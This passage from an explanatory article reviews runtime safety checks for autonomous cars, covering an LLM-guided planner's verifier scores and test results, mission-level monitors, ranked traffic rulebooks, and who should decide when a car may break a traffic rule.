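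A new hazard or a lack of progress can interrupt the manoeuvre and trigger braking or a new search. In one test, the car tried and failed to pass a blocking vehicle on the right. It then reversed to make room, tried the same side again and completed the route.

"Verified" has a limited meaning here. The verifier first rejects trajectories with a predicted collision in the next few seconds, any that pass too close to a pedestrian, and any that end off the road. It scores the rest as

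(5·T + 5·P + 2·L) / 12

where T is 1 if the car keeps enough time to a collision, P is its progress from 0 to 1, and L is 1 if it ends near the middle of a lane. The threshold is 0.43. Stopping in lane scores 7/12, or 0.58, and passes. So does a trajectory that makes full progress but leaves too little time to a collision with another vehicle. The score contains no stop line or waiting time, although the software separately asks the language model about stop signs.

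The table shows what each component added to the planner SparseDriveV2, on 200 simulated routes designed to test unusual situations.

| Components | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| planner alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| with the verifier, braking after a rejection | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| with better scene information as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| with recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |

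The verifier and the brake prevented almost four-fifths of the collisions, but the car finished slightly fewer routes because it often got stuck. Adding recovery manoeuvres let it finish many more, but it had nearly three times as many collisions as with braking alone. On 34 routes, making the verifier stricter by raising its threshold to 0.84 eliminated collisions but increased the number of routes on which the car ran out of time from 2 to 12.

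In a separate comparison on 160 routes, AutoAgent0 completed 83.8% successfully, while the same planner with an RSS fallback completed 55.6%. However, this restricted version of RSS could brake only if braking also scored higher than the planner's trajectory, and the score rewards progress. In one scene with animals on the road, the RSS rules required braking, but the braking did not take effect because of this restriction.

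The simulator was also paused while the language model chose a recovery, which took a median of 4.2 seconds. A car at 50 km/h would travel 58 m in that time. The paper acknowledges that its results therefore do not demonstrate protection during such a delay on a real road. The method seems best suited to cars that have already stopped. Even then, creeping forward or reversing would be among the worst choices after a collision like Cruise's, and a detector that had lost track of the pedestrian would not rule them out.

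### Checking the whole trip

A car can avoid every collision and still fail its mission. Tsai and Hariri (2026) also check for this in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*. Their missions consist of checkpoints to visit, a goal, areas to avoid and a limited amount of fuel. In temporal logic, each checkpoint is an "eventually" requirement with a deadline, and each forbidden area is an "always not" requirement.

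Before the car carries out a high-level command, the monitor predicts the next few steps. At each step it checks the distance to other vehicles, the time to a collision and the road edge, and whether the car can still complete the mission. If any step fails a check, the software rejects the command, and the car keeps its lane and slows down.

Tsai and Hariri tested a mission-level monitor in a simple motorway simulator by corrupting the planner's commands, for example so that the car skipped a checkpoint. Without protection, 44% of 108 missions succeeded. The success rate was also 44% with an ordinary Simplex fallback, because it checked only for driving hazards and never detected a faulty mission. The mission-level monitor raised the success rate to 73% and reduced the share of runs that entered a forbidden area from 31% to 15%.

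When the monitor predicted four steps ahead instead of one, the share of missions that succeeded rose from 52% to 72%, and fallbacks fell from about 17 to about 5 per run. Predicting further ahead brought almost no gain. In runs with no injected fault, the monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of good commands. The reported success rates suggest only about six runs per setting, so these figures are rough.

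The remaining failures had more to do with the fallback than with detection. The car used the fallback in all 30 failed missions, and in 24 of them it ended up violating a driving-safety condition. Slowing down in lane doesn't help a car reach a checkpoint it is about to miss, and in dense traffic it may not keep the car safe.

### A blocked lane and a solid line

Suppose a van breaks down in a narrow street and an autonomous car behind it can pass only by crossing a solid line. The rules forbid the car to cross the line, but they also forbid it to block the road by waiting. An enforcer that treats both rules as absolute finds no acceptable plan, so its fallback stops the car, which has the same result as choosing to wait.

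One response is to drop a duty once the car can no longer fulfil it. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) does this for the RSS rule against hitting someone from behind. The duty lapses when a collision becomes unavoidable, since engineers cannot design a controller to avoid it. But then a car that hits the vehicle ahead at 10 km/h complies just as well as one that hits it at 50 km/h, so the software still needs to prefer the smaller violation.

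When no sequence satisfies every rule, a rulebook can be used to compare the options by ranking the rules. Mehdipour and colleagues trace the framework to a 2019 paper by Censi and colleagues. A rulebook may give two rules the same rank or leave their order open. The ranking of rules produces a ranking of trajectories. In one later version, a trajectory fails if the car could have taken another that violated only lower-ranked rules. Minimum-violation planning searches for the best trajectory directly. In its strict form, it minimises the violation of the highest-ranked rule, then uses the next rule to choose among the remaining trajectories, and so on.

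In this illustrative example, the van is on a street with a 30 km/h limit. The rules are ranked from left to right, and each number is the size of the violation.

| Option | 1. Keep 1 m clear of people and vehicles | 2. Do not block the lane for over 30 s | 3. Do not cross the line | 4. Keep to the speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wait for a minute | 0 | 30 s | 0 | 0 |
| squeeze past inside the lane | 0.6 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
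| cross the line at 25 km/h | 0 | 0 | 5 s | 0 |
| cross the line at 40 km/h | 0 | 0 | 3 s | 10 km/h |

Rule 1 excludes squeezing past, and rule 2 excludes waiting. Rule 3 then favours the faster crossing, because the car spends 2 seconds less over the line. The car would break the speed limit by 10 km/h for this small gain, since any improvement on a higher rule outweighs every improvement on a lower one. If rule 3 only measured whether the car crossed the line, both crossings would tie and rule 4 would favour the slower one.

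Exchanging rules 2 and 3 changes the outcome completely. The car then waits for as long as the van is there.

### Restoring feasibility

Wu and Lyu (2026), in *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement*, object to fixed rankings because the right compromise depends on the situation. They were partly motivated by reports of robotaxis blocking ambulances in San Francisco and Austin. Their method divides the rules into hard ones, which the car must never break, and negotiable ones. Each negotiable rule φ gets an allowance δ, and the software requires

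ρ(φ) ≥ −δ

where ρ is the robustness. It then looks for the trajectory with the smallest sum of allowances. If the sum is zero, the rules did not conflict.

Adding up allowances again mixes different units. In the van example, squeezing past has the smallest total, 0.6, because 0.6 m is a smaller number than 3 s. Making clearance a hard rule fixes this within the method, but it already ranks the rules in two levels.

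Several trajectories may also need the same total, so a second stage compares their consequences. This stage may accept a total somewhat above the minimum. For each nearby road user, it estimates risk as the probability of a collision times its severity times the person's vulnerability. It discards a trajectory if another would lower the risk for someone without raising it for anyone else. The remaining trajectories form the Pareto front, on which reducing one person's risk means increasing another's.

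In one simulated scene, the car waits at a red light when an out-of-control vehicle approaches from behind. The first stage steers the car slightly into the emergency lane, which is the smallest possible violation. The second stage accelerates and moves the car further into that lane, which breaks the traffic rule more but is safer because it gets the car out of the way sooner.

In the other scene, an ambulance approaches from behind while a pedestrian steps out in front. The only hard rule is to stay on the drivable area, and the rule to keep 2 m from the pedestrian can be relaxed. Severity is measured in a way that grows with the other party's mass. With the published values and the same scale for both, hitting the ambulance counts as almost six times as bad as hitting the pedestrian at the same relative speed and probability. Wu and Lyu do not add these risks together, so the ratio doesn't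 decide the outcome by itself. But they choose the trajectory on the Pareto front that is closest to what an ordinary controller would have done, and this criterion doesn't depend on who might be hurt.

The experiments cover two scenes and give no success rates or computing times. The method also plans only 2 seconds ahead, which is less than the wait at a stop sign.

### Who ranks the rules, and whether software may break one

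Someone always ranks the rules, even if only by writing the code, and cars can act on a ranking that nobody chose openly. In the Waymo school-bus recall, the software put clearing the way for priority vehicles ahead of waiting for the bus. A published rulebook would at least let outsiders object to the ranking before a car acted on it.

Mehdipour and colleagues found no consensus on how autonomous vehicles should follow ranked rules. Their example ranks clearance from pedestrians above staying in lane, and staying in lane above the speed limit. Few people would dispute this ranking, but it does not determine how long a car should wait behind a van. Some researchers have tried to learn priorities from people, by asking them to choose between pairs of trajectories or collecting crowd-sourced judgements on 92 traffic scenarios. Such judgements show what people find reasonable, but they are a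 poor basis for deciding which laws a car may break, because many drivers break traffic laws themselves, for example by rolling through stop signs.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue for regulating the RSS parameters, and their argument applies even more strongly to rankings of rules. A company that ranks saving its passengers' time above the rule against crossing a solid line shifts risk onto oncoming drivers, who never agreed to it.

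Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, an autonomous vehicle must put itself into a minimal-risk state if it could continue only by breaking traffic law. That means stopping in as safe a place as possible with its hazard lights on. The vehicle may then propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who decides whether to approve it. The act also gives human life the highest priority when harm is unavoidable, and forbids weighing people by personal characteristics.

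Human approval suits the case of the broken-down van, because the car is stationary and can wait for an answer. Waiting also gives the software a chance to notice that it has misjudged the scene. In the tests of *AutoAgent0*, one language model misread the motion of a blocking vehicle, but it braked and waited, then recognised the blockage and drove round it. Human approval can still be wrong, as the remote assistant's answer about the school bus in Austin was.

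When an out-of-control vehicle approaches from behind, no supervisor can respond in time. If the car may never break a rule, it has to stay in its lane and be hit, even when the emergency lane beside it is empty. It seems right to let software break a minor rule in such a case, provided that people have ranked the rules beforehand, that the ranking puts protecting people from injury above all traffic rules, and that the car records which rule it broke and why. Saving time would not justify breaking a rule.
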